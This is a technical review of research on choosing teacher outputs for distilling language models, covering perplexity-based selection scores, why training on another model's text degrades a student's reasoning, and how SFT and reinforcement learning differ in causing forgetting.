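Developers often have several correct answers to the same prompt and need to choose one before training. The simplest measure of how well an answer fits the student is the average log-probability the student assigns to its tokens, $s(y) = -\log \text{PPL}(y)$, which is highest for the answer with the lowest perplexity.

Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, choose the answer with the highest score, a method they call GRAPE. They collected six models' answers to about 80,000 prompts in programming, mathematics and logic, and checked them for correctness. After training on the selected answers, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.5 across the benchmarks. It averaged 38.8 with answers from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest of the six, and 31.7 with three times as many randomly chosen answers. Across four students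 that had only been pretrained, the largest gain over training on the 405B model's answers was 13.8 points.

GRAPE chooses the answers most familiar to the student from among those written by other models. Zhang and colleagues did not use the student's own answers because they worried that a student trained only on its own text would stop acquiring knowledge and reinforce its biases.

A high average also favours simple, poor answers, so Xu and colleagues combined fit with quality in the compatibility-adjusted reward:

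$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}$$

Here $r$ is the average quality of a teacher's answers, as judged by a separate scoring model, and $L$ is their average loss under the student. Xu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 3. A teacher with a quality of 12 and a loss of 1 then has a CAR of 3, while a weaker teacher with a quality of 10 and a loss of 0.5 has a CAR of 4 and is the better choice.

They tested the measure with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Across five students, CAR's ranking of the teachers had an average correlation of 0.889 with the students' results, compared with 0.871 for quality alone and 0.432 for perplexity alone. The adjustment for fit therefore added very little to the quality score.

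Ordinary perplexity also treats an answer as unfamiliar if the student would have expressed the same idea in other words. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, tried to correct this with self-aligned perplexity. They add the student's own answer to a different question, $e$, to the prompt as an example of its style:

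$$\text{PPL}_{\text{self}}(y) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid e,\, x,\, y_{<t})\Big)$$

For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, Claude's direct answers had a lower ordinary perplexity than step-by-step answers (1.96 against 2.09) but produced a less accurate student (59.2% against 62.7%). Self-aligned perplexity ranked the two correctly, at 2.45 for direct answers and 2.26 for step-by-step answers. The researchers used 50 sample answers to choose among combinations of teacher and prompt for each task. This gave an average accuracy of 64.19%, compared with 62.97% for the average combination and 63.53% for the best single one. The gain over the average was larger, up to 3.5 points, on tasks where students benefited most from extra training data.

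*The Signal is in the Steps* (Just, Ko and Jia, 2025) found that averaging log-probability over the whole text worked for short answers from one teacher but failed for long reasoning traces from varied teachers. Scoring each step with only the few steps before it as context raised mathematics accuracy by up to 9.4%. *LARK* (2026), a later paper on choosing traces, applies this score with four previous steps as context. However, *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that methods based on log-probability consistently prefer traces with longer steps, so they may partly measure how the teacher divides up its text.

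Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, score only the part of a trace where the student needs help. The student first tries each problem five times. If it makes a mistake, the teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, receives one of the wrong attempts and writes five corrections. Each correction keeps the valid beginning of the attempt, $h$, and continues with new text, $c$. The branching point reachability score is the student's average log-probability over the first eight sentences of that new text, which contain $|W|$ tokens:

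$$\text{BPR} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i=1}^{|W|}\log p(c_i \mid x,\, h,\, c_{<i})$$

Later tokens follow text that is already back on track, so they tend to be likely in every candidate, which obscures the differences between candidates. The table compares ways of producing the labels for Llama-3.1-8B, with results averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
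| Teacher solves the problem without seeing the student's attempt | 75.9 |
| Random correct candidate | 76.6 |
| Candidate with the highest score over the whole correction | 77.3 |
| Candidate with the highest BPR | 79.0 |

Scoring the whole correction gained only 0.7 points over a random choice, while scoring just its first eight sentences gained 2.4. Zhu and colleagues chose the eight-sentence window because it did best on these same benchmarks, so its advantage is probably somewhat overstated. How the teacher wrote the corrections mattered more than how they were selected. The teacher normally received different instructions depending on whether the student kept making the same mistake, and using one instruction for every problem lowered accuracy to 72.9%, even with BPR selection.

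### How well perplexity predicts the outcome

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*. They had eleven teachers solve 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five students that had only been pretrained on each teacher's traces. They measured the surprisal of each token, which is its negative log-probability. The average surprisal is the logarithm of perplexity. The table shows results for six of the teachers with Qwen2.5-7B as the student.

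| Teacher | Average surprisal | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 47.6 |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 47.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 42.7 |

The most surprising traces gave the worst result, but the least surprising ones were not the best. Across all eleven teachers, average surprisal correlated at 0.49 with the students' final accuracy, ranging from 0.24 for Qwen3-14B to 0.70 for Qwen2.5-3B. A quality score based on word frequencies, computed without the student, had a higher correlation of 0.65.

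The lowest surprisal can't be the ideal, because a text whose tokens all had a probability of 1 would leave the student unchanged. Yang and colleagues therefore looked for tokens that are unlikely but still among the student's leading candidates. Their rank-surprisal ratio divides each trace's total rank by its total surprisal:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_t \min(r_t,\, 100)}{\sum_t -\log p(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})}$$

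The rank $r_t$ is 1 for the student's most likely token, 2 for the next, and so on. Lower ratios are better. A first-choice token with a probability of 0.9 has a ratio of 9.5, and a token with a probability of 0.0001 at rank 500 has a ratio of 10.9. If "makes", which has a probability of 0.02, is the student's second choice, its ratio is 0.5.

This ratio had an average correlation of 0.86 with the students' accuracy. It was also better for choosing among 33 traces for each problem, as Qwen3-14B scored 78.6 with the lowest-ratio traces, 73.4 with the least surprising ones and 70.2 with random ones. But the ratio depends on the limit on rank, and lowering that limit from 100 to 50 reduced the correlation to 0.70. The ratio also gives an excellent score to "makes", a word with no mathematical content. It may therefore predict which traces a student can learn from without identifying what the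 student learns from them.

These correlations come from students that had only been pretrained, so they measure gains rather than damage. They still fit one of the clearest cases of damage, in which GPT-OSS-120B's answers made Qwen3-8B worse at programming. GPT-OSS-120B was the second-worst of the eleven teachers for every student, and traces from its smaller relative, GPT-OSS-20B, were by far the most surprising in the table. Perplexity is therefore useful for spotting text that is very unlike the student's own, but much less useful for ranking teachers whose text is moderately familiar.

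An average over tokens may also miss differences in reasoning between traces. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* tentatively attributes the damage to a reasoning style that the student uses badly. An experiment with lists of numbers is also evidence against perplexity as the cause.

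## Reasoning in another model's style

In May 2026, the researchers who ran the pirate experiment published tests of four possible reasons why training on another model's text harms a student. They trained Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek students on other models' replies to prompts from Alpaca, an early dataset of chat requests. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the student's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Each student then attempted 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. MATH-500 and a collection of olympiad problems require long mathematical solutions, IFEval tests instruction following, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects.

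The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU. Some became much worse at mathematics, and the size of the drop varied widely with the pairing of student and teacher. On MATH-500, the losses were greater on harder problems. An MMLU answer is a single letter, while an olympiad solution can run to thousands of tokens, so the training seems to harm long reasoning more than knowledge. Removing the few simple mathematics problems in Alpaca made no difference, so bad mathematics in the labels does not explain the loss.

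### Weak teachers, surprising text and noise

Qwen students got worse even after training on replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are both stronger models. When the researchers fitted a line to the results for all the pairs, it predicted a substantial loss even for a teacher exactly as good as the student. Imitating a weaker model therefore doesn't fully explain the losses, though it might contribute to some of them, because chat replies give some indication of their writer's ability and a student that learns to write like a less capable model might also solve problems like one.

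The teacher's ability probably still matters. The Llama models are poor at mathematics, and training on their replies tended to harm the other students. These teachers account for most of the correlation between a teacher's weakness and its student's loss. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.389.

Perplexity was also a poor predictor, since it correlated only weakly with the loss. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B continue sequences of three-digit numbers and trained students on the resulting lists. These had a higher perplexity than the chat replies but did much less damage.

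This shows that high perplexity alone isn't enough to cause the damage, but unlikely tokens could still do harm. Numbers in a list vary from one example to the next, so the updates they cause probably largely cancel out, while phrases a teacher uses often move the student in the same direction in every reply. Wu and colleagues undid most of the damage from human solutions by leaving unlikely tokens out of the loss, and de la Fuente and Conmy found a similar effect with a stronger model's text. After training on answers by Claude Opus, Qwen3-32B scored 48% on GPQA, down from about 70%. When they left out the 5% of tokens to which the student gave the lowest probability, it scored 63%. Those tokens may be where the two models' styles differ most, in which case the explanations based on unlikely tokens and unfamiliar style partly overlap.

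The third explanation the researchers considered was that off-model text might produce erratic updates, which would affect the student like random noise added to its weights. To test this, they trained students on an equal mixture of the students' own replies and the teacher's. A system prompt, which is text placed before the user's request, labeled the student's replies as mode A and the teacher's as mode B. After training, the students solved mathematics problems as well as before in mode A but worse in mode B. Random damage to the weights would have lowered their scores in both modes.

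The experiment shows that one set of weights can hold both a good and a bad way of reasoning. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training on a teacher's text, because half of the training mixture was the student's own output, which may have preserved its original way of reasoning.

### Five tests of the style explanation

The researchers favour the remaining explanation, that the student adopts a reasoning style it uses badly. A model's style is the phrases, order of steps, checks and ways of breaking up a problem that it habitually uses. Qwen models, for instance, typeset their mathematics and divide it up with formatting marks, often even in chat, but they stopped doing so after training on Llama-3.1-8B's replies. Developers had trained these models with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for solving problems in their own style, so their skill may not carry over fully to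 a different one.

The researchers offer five pieces of evidence, which they consider weak individually but convincing together. The best is how easily the students recovered. When training on Llama-3.1-8B's replies had made students worse, the researchers trained them further on the students' own chat replies from before that training. A small number of examples usually restored most of their accuracy in mathematics. So few examples of ordinary chat could hardly have taught them to solve olympiad problems, which means most of the skill must have survived in the weights.

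The recovery may not have been due to the student's own style, since good chat replies from any model might have had the same effect. De la Fuente and Conmy later tested this by training Qwen3-32B on 9,963 answers by Claude Opus, mixed with 2,956 answers written by either the student or Claude Sonnet to unrelated everyday prompts.

| Training data | GPQA score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | about 70 |
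| Claude Opus's answers | 48.0 |
| Claude Opus's answers, with everyday answers by Claude Sonnet | 38.9 |
| Claude Opus's answers, with everyday answers by Qwen3-32B | 71.7 |

Only the student's own everyday answers prevented the loss in its score. Each set of everyday answers was used in just one training run, but the gap between the two results is very large. Both runs included the everyday answers from the start, so the table shows how to prevent the loss but not how to reverse it. In a separate run, de la Fuente and Conmy trained the student on Claude Opus's answers first and added the student's own answers only afterward, and its score returned to 71.2%.

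Students also did better when the researchers prefilled their answers, giving them an opening to continue. The openings came from answers Qwen wrote before it was trained on Llama's text. A good opening can help any model by giving away part of the solution, so the researchers also gave Qwen openings to Llama models. Accuracy rose much faster in the Qwen student. This fits the idea that the openings restored Qwen's earlier way of reasoning, although Qwen may simply be better at finishing a solution that starts well.

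The number lists are the third piece of evidence, because they have no reasoning style for the student to learn. But they also contain almost no language, so many other explanations would fit the same result.

The fourth test used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which can answer either directly or after writing a reasoning trace. The researchers trained them on another model's direct answers, then evaluated them with reasoning traces turned on. These students lost less ability, which is consistent with the harm coming from changes to how a student writes its reasoning, but also with the students having learned to imitate a weaker model only when answering directly.

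The last test, inoculation prompting, had the most mixed results. In this method, the developer adds text to the training prompts that calls for the unwanted behaviour, then removes it for testing. The student may then learn to show the behaviour only when the prompt calls for it. The researchers placed examples of Llama-3.1-8B's replies before each training prompt, either in the system prompt or as earlier turns of a conversation. This reduced the loss somewhat for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 but did less for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-4B. As a control, they used ten replies by Qwen3-30B instead. These never prevented the loss, so the protection depended on showing the teacher's own text.

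At least four of the five tests used Llama-3.1-8B as the teacher, so they do not clearly separate the effect of its style from the effect of its weakness at math. A student that had learned to imitate weak math would also recover when reminded of its own writing and be unharmed by lists of numbers. The losses caused by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are better evidence that style matters separately. So is de la Fuente and Conmy's comparison, in which the teacher was a strong model and only the student's own text helped.

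Another of their results fits the style explanation less well. On GPQA, the student did better after training on its own rewrites than on another model's, but this advantage did not extend to two other tests. MMLU showed no clear difference, as the style explanation predicts for such short answers. But on 400 problems from MATH, which do require long reasoning, the student lost accuracy with both versions. That loss seems to come from the training itself, whichever model wrote the text.

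The pirate answers did little or no harm in mathematics, so strange vocabulary is not enough to cause the loss. A model playing a pirate may still arrange its steps and check its work in its usual way, and they may be the parts of style that matter. This is a guess, because the researchers did not measure those habits.

### Habits copied from the training text

One such habit is backtracking, where a model stops and reconsiders an earlier step. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions, using 40,000 explanations by Kimi K3, a much stronger model, as labels. They measured how backtracking changed by counting phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" in the reasoning.

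| Text | Traces with any backtracking phrase | Phrases per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 11.9 |
| Kimi K3's explanations | 10.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B after SFT on them | 12.6% | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B after two more rounds on its own answers | 14.6% | 0.33 |

The student almost completely dropped a habit it had previously shown in every trace, and ended up very close to the training text. Further training on its own answers barely changed this, because the student wrote those answers after taking on the new style. In the May experiments, students recovered by training on text from before the damage, so whether a student's own writing can restore a habit depends on when the student wrote it.

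The explanations rarely backtrack, but this may have little to do with how Kimi K3 normally reasons. Aneesh and colleagues had shown it the correct product and asked for a concise explanation of 150 to 300 words under fixed headings. With the answer already in the prompt, there was little to reconsider. The style the student copied may therefore have come as much from these instructions as from the choice of teacher.

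The measure is also crude, because it counts phrases whether or not the model revised anything, and Aneesh and colleagues had not compared it with human judgements. But the change was not limited to the word "wait". Excluding that word, the starting model still used 6.2 such phrases per 1,000 tokens.

Training on the new style raised the student's accuracy from 1.2% to 31.0%, which is unsurprising for a student that could hardly predict reactions before. A stronger student, Qwen3.8-27B, rose from 26.3% to 79.0% on the same explanations and passed Kimi K3, which scored 57.4% without training on this dataset. Before training, Qwen3.8-27B had finished its reasoning within the length limit on only 40.8% of the problems, and it was right on 54.2% of those. Part of its gain therefore came from learning to reason briefly, so an unfamiliar style can help when the student's own reasoning is longer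 than the task needs.

Prompting did not restore useful backtracking in the smaller student. When Aneesh and colleagues told it to consider alternatives, it used more than twice as many backtracking phrases, but its accuracy did not improve. When they told it that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, it abandoned 31% of its correct answers and corrected only 6% of its wrong ones. They suspect that the student never learned when and how to revise because its training text rarely showed revisions. They did not run the same tests on the starting model, so the student may have been no better at revising chemistry answers before this training.

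Researchers had also seen earlier generations of models copy style without gaining skill. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained-only models such as Llama 2 on chat data and compared their token probabilities with those of the starting models. After LoRA training, the probabilities differed mainly in the first 5% of each sentence. The student had learned new ways to begin a sentence but completed it largely from what it already knew. Training all the weights changed the probabilities throughout the sentence and made the answers less accurate. Students that copied a long, detailed style sometimes invented facts to fill it, while students trained on simplified versions of the same answers did so less.

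### Suppressed and erased abilities

A student that no longer shows an ability on tests may still have it in its weights. The ability is suppressed if a different prompt or a little unrelated training brings it back, and erased if the student would have to relearn it. Recovery after a little chat training suggests suppression, but LoRA might make suppression unusually likely, because its added weights may change the student's behavior without overwriting much.

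The May researchers therefore repeated their main tests while training all the weights of the smaller students. The Qwen students again lost ability except in the mode that used their own replies, and they recovered fully after training on their earlier text. Llama-3.3-70B, however, did worse in both modes and recovered only part of its accuracy. The researchers suggest that it could not easily distinguish its own replies from those of its smaller relative, Llama-3.1-8B, but they do not know why this would matter only when all the weights change.

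They also gave a damaged Qwen3-30B up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The gap between this student and the starting model narrowed with more attempts but never closed. Narrowing is weak evidence that an ability is intact, because a large loss of reliability can have almost no effect on this measure. If training cuts a student's chance of solving a problem from 50% to 10% per attempt, its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is still 99.9%.

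When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward damaged students for correct answers to olympiad problems, some recovered much more than others, although better training settings might have helped. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports a more complete recovery in students trained on reasoning with deliberate errors. Reinforcement learning brought them close to the accuracy of students whose SFT data had no errors, whatever the share of corrupted examples. But reinforcement learning on a task can teach a new skill as well as restore an old one, so it is a weaker test of what survived than training on a little unrelated chat.

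Some students seem to lose accuracy because they no longer reason before answering. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry answers with an empty block in place of the reasoning trace. The student then wrote a complete trace on only 60% of the GSM8K word problems and scored 80% overall. It was right on 98% of the problems where it wrote a complete trace, which means it was right on only about half of the rest. On new chemistry questions, it wrote no traces at all, yet its accuracy rose, so a developer who checked only chemistry would have missed the loss on GSM8K.

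When Twist and colleagues left the empty block out of the loss, the student continued to write traces on most GSM8K problems. Training on the empty block had apparently taught the student to skip its reasoning, and it kept much of its skill when it did reason. This also qualifies the May result, in which students trained on direct answers kept more of their ability when the researchers switched reasoning back on. Training without traces can stop a student from reasoning if the format rewards an empty trace.

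De la Fuente and Conmy found a related failure after training all of Qwen3-32B's weights on Claude Opus's answers. The student gave a readable final answer to about 71% of GPQA questions, down from about 98%. Their analysis suggests that a higher length limit would not have helped, because when the student did answer, it usually did so well before the limit. It failed to finish mainly on hard questions, so its accuracy on the questions it finished overstates how well it reasons. Even on those questions, it scored lower than the starting model, so the loss came partly from worse reasoning as well as from failing to reach an answer.

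Experiments with simple facts offer a possible mechanism for suppression. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a small model facts about invented people, then trained it only on new people. With some choices of new facts, the model's recall of one group of old facts collapsed early but partly returned without further practice on them, so the old facts must have survived the collapse. Recall then slowly declined.

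Palit and colleagues reproduced this in a two-layer network. The input for each fact is a vector called a key:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is a direction that all the facts share, $e_i$ is specific to fact $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the facts have in common. Let $h_a$ be the network's internal representation of an old fact. Early in the new training, it moves approximately according to

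$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average, over the new facts, of the gradient of the loss with respect to their representations. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact it is, so all the old facts move together. They remain distinct from one another, but the shared movement raises the scores of the new answers above those of the old ones. In this network, the collapse happens only if the new answers are concentrated in one part of the vocabulary. If they are spread across all of it, the errors point in different directions and mostly cancel.

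The recovery depends on normalization, which rescales each representation to a fixed length. As the shared part grows, rescaling shrinks the part that identifies each fact. This helps at first, because the identifying parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts, the shrinking hinders it, so training reverses the shift and the old facts become readable again. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts build up and cause the slow, lasting decline.

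Palit and colleagues also tested this in a pretrained language model, where removing a single direction from each weight update restored the old facts. They studied only facts, so applying their account to reasoning is speculative. A teacher's style could act as the shared direction, because it pushes every answer the same way whatever the problem. That would fit the quick recoveries in the May experiments and might help explain why some students get worse early in training and then improve.

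*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a fast change in what a model writes from a slow drift in its internal representations, caused by noise that accumulates over many updates. After the fast change, but before the drift has gone far, a model can appear to have lost an ability that it still has. The evidence comes mainly from training on a narrower range of data, not on another model's text. If the same holds for distillation, a student that recovers easily after a short training run might not after a much longer one.

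## Loss of abilities outside the training task

A student can get better at the task it is trained on and worse at tasks outside its training data. Researchers call this decline forgetting. Huang and colleagues measured a different loss in Qwen3-8B, which was greatest in programming, the subject the model was trained on.

### Gains and drops

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, measured the two effects separately. They trained instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on one of three tasks: IFEval's precise instructions, MMLU's academic questions or Countdown's arithmetic puzzles. They compared three ways of training:

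- SFT on correct answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model.
- Self-SFT, which uses correct answers the student wrote before training.
- Reinforcement learning (RL), in which the student keeps writing new answers and training makes the correct ones more likely. The algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer with others the student wrote for the same prompt.

They defined gain and drop as

$$\text{gain} = a_{\text{after}}(\mathcal{T}) - a_{\text{before}}(\mathcal{T}), \qquad \text{drop} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[a_{\text{before}}(\mathcal{T}'_j) - a_{\text{after}}(\mathcal{T}'_j)\big]$$

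Here $a$ is accuracy, $\mathcal{T}$ is the training task and $\mathcal{T}'_1, \dots, \mathcal{T}'_M$ are the other tasks, which included MATH and two safety tests. A negative drop means the student improved on the other tasks.

| Student and training task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
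| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT on the larger model's answers raised accuracy on every training task, but the average drop on other tasks was often larger than the gain. The Llama student lost more of its other abilities than the Qwen student, even though its teacher was also a Llama model. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B had a win rate of 41.6% in a GPT-4 comparison of chat ability. After SFT on Countdown, the rate was 0.0%, which suggests that the student had stopped replying as a chat assistant at all. After RL, it was 42.0%.

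Chen and colleagues looked for the part of GRPO that protects the student from forgetting. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not compare answers within a group, cut Llama-3.1-8B's gain on Countdown from 60.4 to 7.5 points but still caused no forgetting. The protection therefore most likely came from training on on-policy text.

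### The student's own answers go out of date

Self-SFT also reduced abilities outside the training task, so the harm does not come only from training on another model's writing. The table gives the drops for the two smallest students.

| Student and training task | SFT | Self-SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
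| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

Both students showed more forgetting on MMLU after training on their own answers (Self-SFT) than after training on the larger model's. The learning rate explains part of this. When Chen and colleagues cut it to a tenth, Self-SFT caused less forgetting, but the student no longer reached the same accuracy on the training task, even with ten epochs instead of two.

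Iterative-SFT, which trains on fresh answers, worked much better. At the start of each epoch, the current student writes new answers, and training uses the correct ones. Chen and colleagues tested this with two Qwen students on IFEval and MMLU. The students matched or passed the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's answers, with little or no more forgetting than GRPO caused. The Iterative-SFT students trained for more epochs than the Self-SFT students, so they did not avoid forgetting by training less.

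The derivative of the SFT loss for each token, $p_k - Q_k$, suggests a reason. If the student's current weights generate the label, the target $Q_k$ is 1 with probability $p_k$ and 0 otherwise, so the derivative averages to zero. Removing wrong answers is then the only source of a consistent update. Once the weights have changed, the old answers no longer match the student's probabilities, and further passes over them train the student towards their particular wording. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the difference between Self-SFT and Iterative-SFT.

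It also helps reconcile their results with those of de la Fuente and Conmy, who prevented a loss of abilities by using the student's own everyday answers. Those answers came from outside the training task, whereas all the answers in Self-SFT came from the one narrow training task.

### Old and new abilities as two bell curves

The success of RL looks odd at first. SFT minimizes forward KL, which penalises a student for missing anything in the target, so it might be expected to preserve old abilities. RL with a penalty for leaving the starting model minimizes reverse KL to the target

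$$q^*(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting model, $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. Chen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.05, which multiplies the weight of a correct answer by $e^{20}$, or almost 500 million. The target is therefore practically the starting model with its wrong answers removed. Self-SFT draws its labels from nearly the same distribution, so the difference in forgetting must come from how each method approaches the target.

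Chen and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which answers are points on a line. A bell curve centred at −3 with 75% of the probability represents the old abilities, and a narrower one centred at 3.5 with the other 25% represents the new task. They scored the student by its overlap with each curve, where 1 is complete overlap, and stopped training when its overlap with the new curve had risen by 0.9.

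In the first experiment, the student was a single bell curve centred near the old abilities. A single curve can reach the new task only by moving or widening, so it has to give up much of its old position. Its overlap with the old curve fell by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL. The student forgot slightly less under forward KL because its curve widened and more of it stayed in the old position.

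The result reversed when the student had two bell curves, one near the old abilities and a spare one at 0.5. Under reverse KL, the spare curve moved to the new task and the old one hardly changed. Under forward KL, every training sample came from the new task's curve, where the student had almost no probability. The spare curve first widened, and then the student moved probability from the old curve to cover the samples. The student's overlap with the old abilities fell by 0.12. A lower learning rate prevented this, but the student then failed to learn the new task.

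A language model can write in many distinct ways, so two curves probably represent it better. But reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when Chen and colleagues placed the spare curve 4 to 6 units from the new task instead of 3. On-policy training may therefore protect less against forgetting when the student has to learn something very different from what it already writes.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, proved why forward KL takes weight from the old abilities. Let $\beta$ be the share of probability the student $p_\beta$ gives to old behaviour, and let $q_{\text{new}}$ be the distribution of the new training text. If the old and new text do not overlap, the forward KL is

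$$D_{\text{KL}}(q_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_\beta) = \log\frac{1}{1-\beta} + D_{\text{KL}}(q_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}})$$

where $p_{\text{new}}$ is the student's version of the new behaviour. The first term is 1.39 when $\beta$ is 0.75, 0.69 when it is 0.5 and zero when it is 0. Training can always reduce the loss by taking more weight from the old behaviour, even if the student has already learned the new behaviour perfectly.

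For reverse KL, the target gives the old behaviour a share $\alpha$, and the loss is lowest when $\beta = \alpha$. With bell curves of equal width, the pull on an old curve that is already correct shrinks with the factor $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the curves in standard deviations. This factor is 0.61 at a distance of 2 and 0.01 at a distance of 6.

The comparison favours reverse KL because its target includes the old behaviour, while forward KL is trained only on new text. When Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan mixed a fraction $\lambda$ of old text into the training data, as replay does, forward KL kept a share $\lambda$ of the old behaviour. So in their theoretical model, the missing old text matters as much as the choice of divergence. The proof can't fully explain the RL experiments, where students kept their abilities without training on the other tasks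 and mostly without needing the penalty that keeps them close to the starting model.

### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose a simpler rule in *RL's Razor*: the more training changes a model's answers on the new task, the more the model forgets on other tasks. They measure the change as the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, averaged over the starting model's answers. A developer could therefore estimate forgetting without testing the model's earlier abilities.

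They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and using software tools. For the first two tasks, the SFT labels were correct answers from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. They tried many training settings to compare SFT and RL at equal accuracy on the new task. RL left the model's other abilities almost unchanged, but in mathematics even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss in other abilities. Larger students with 7 and 14 billion weights showed the same trade-off in science.

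To test the rule more thoroughly, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. They then trained it further on the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many sets of labels were equally correct. A curve based on KL distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across SFT and RL. The size of the weight changes explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, KL distance explained 71%.

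In the most informative test, Shenfeld and colleagues chose labels that would keep the network close to its starting point. For each image, they took the starting network's probabilities, removed the wrong answers and rescaled the rest. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL, so the forgetting seen with SFT depends on the labels rather than the algorithm.

The same calculation explains why training a student on its own correct answers should be safe. Rejection sampling gives the distribution closest to the starting model among all those that contain only correct answers. Its distance from the starting model, this time averaged over the new distribution's answers, is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the chance that the starting model answers correctly. If $P$ is 0.8, the distance is 0.22. If a teacher instead always gives one correct answer that the student would write only 2% of the time,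 a student that copies it perfectly moves a distance of 3.91 but is no more accurate than one that matches the rejection-sampled distribution.

Self-SFT did not stay this close in practice. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on MMLU, the KL distance for Llama-3.2-1B was 39.3 after Self-SFT and 4.1 after GRPO. The formula describes an ideal student that matches the whole distribution of correct answers, but a real student trains repeatedly on a few samples from that distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues tested an RL method that amounts to SFT on the student's correct answers, with new answers sampled at every step. It caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, which supports the Iterative-SFT result.

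Chen and colleagues also found exceptions to the distance rule. On MMLU, SFT on the larger model's answers moved Llama-3.2-1B further than Self-SFT did (48.4 against 39.3), yet the student forgot less. Distance also gave the wrong order of forgetting in three of the other five combinations of small student and task. Across all their runs, KL distance and forgetting had a correlation of 0.52. This is a rough test because they estimated each distance from 100 examples and combined tasks whose distances differed enormously. Still, the rule separates RL from SFT much better than one kind of SFT from another.

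*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a similar exception in a small experiment with a different measure of distance. SFT and on-policy distillation moved the student almost equally far (0.01093 and 0.01092), but the student kept 83% of its other abilities after SFT and 95% after on-policy distillation.

A theorem in *TMS* does guarantee that a small enough change causes little forgetting, but it measures the change on prompts from the old tasks:

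$$|\text{change in score}| \le \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{after}} \,\|\, p_{\text{before}})}\Big]$$

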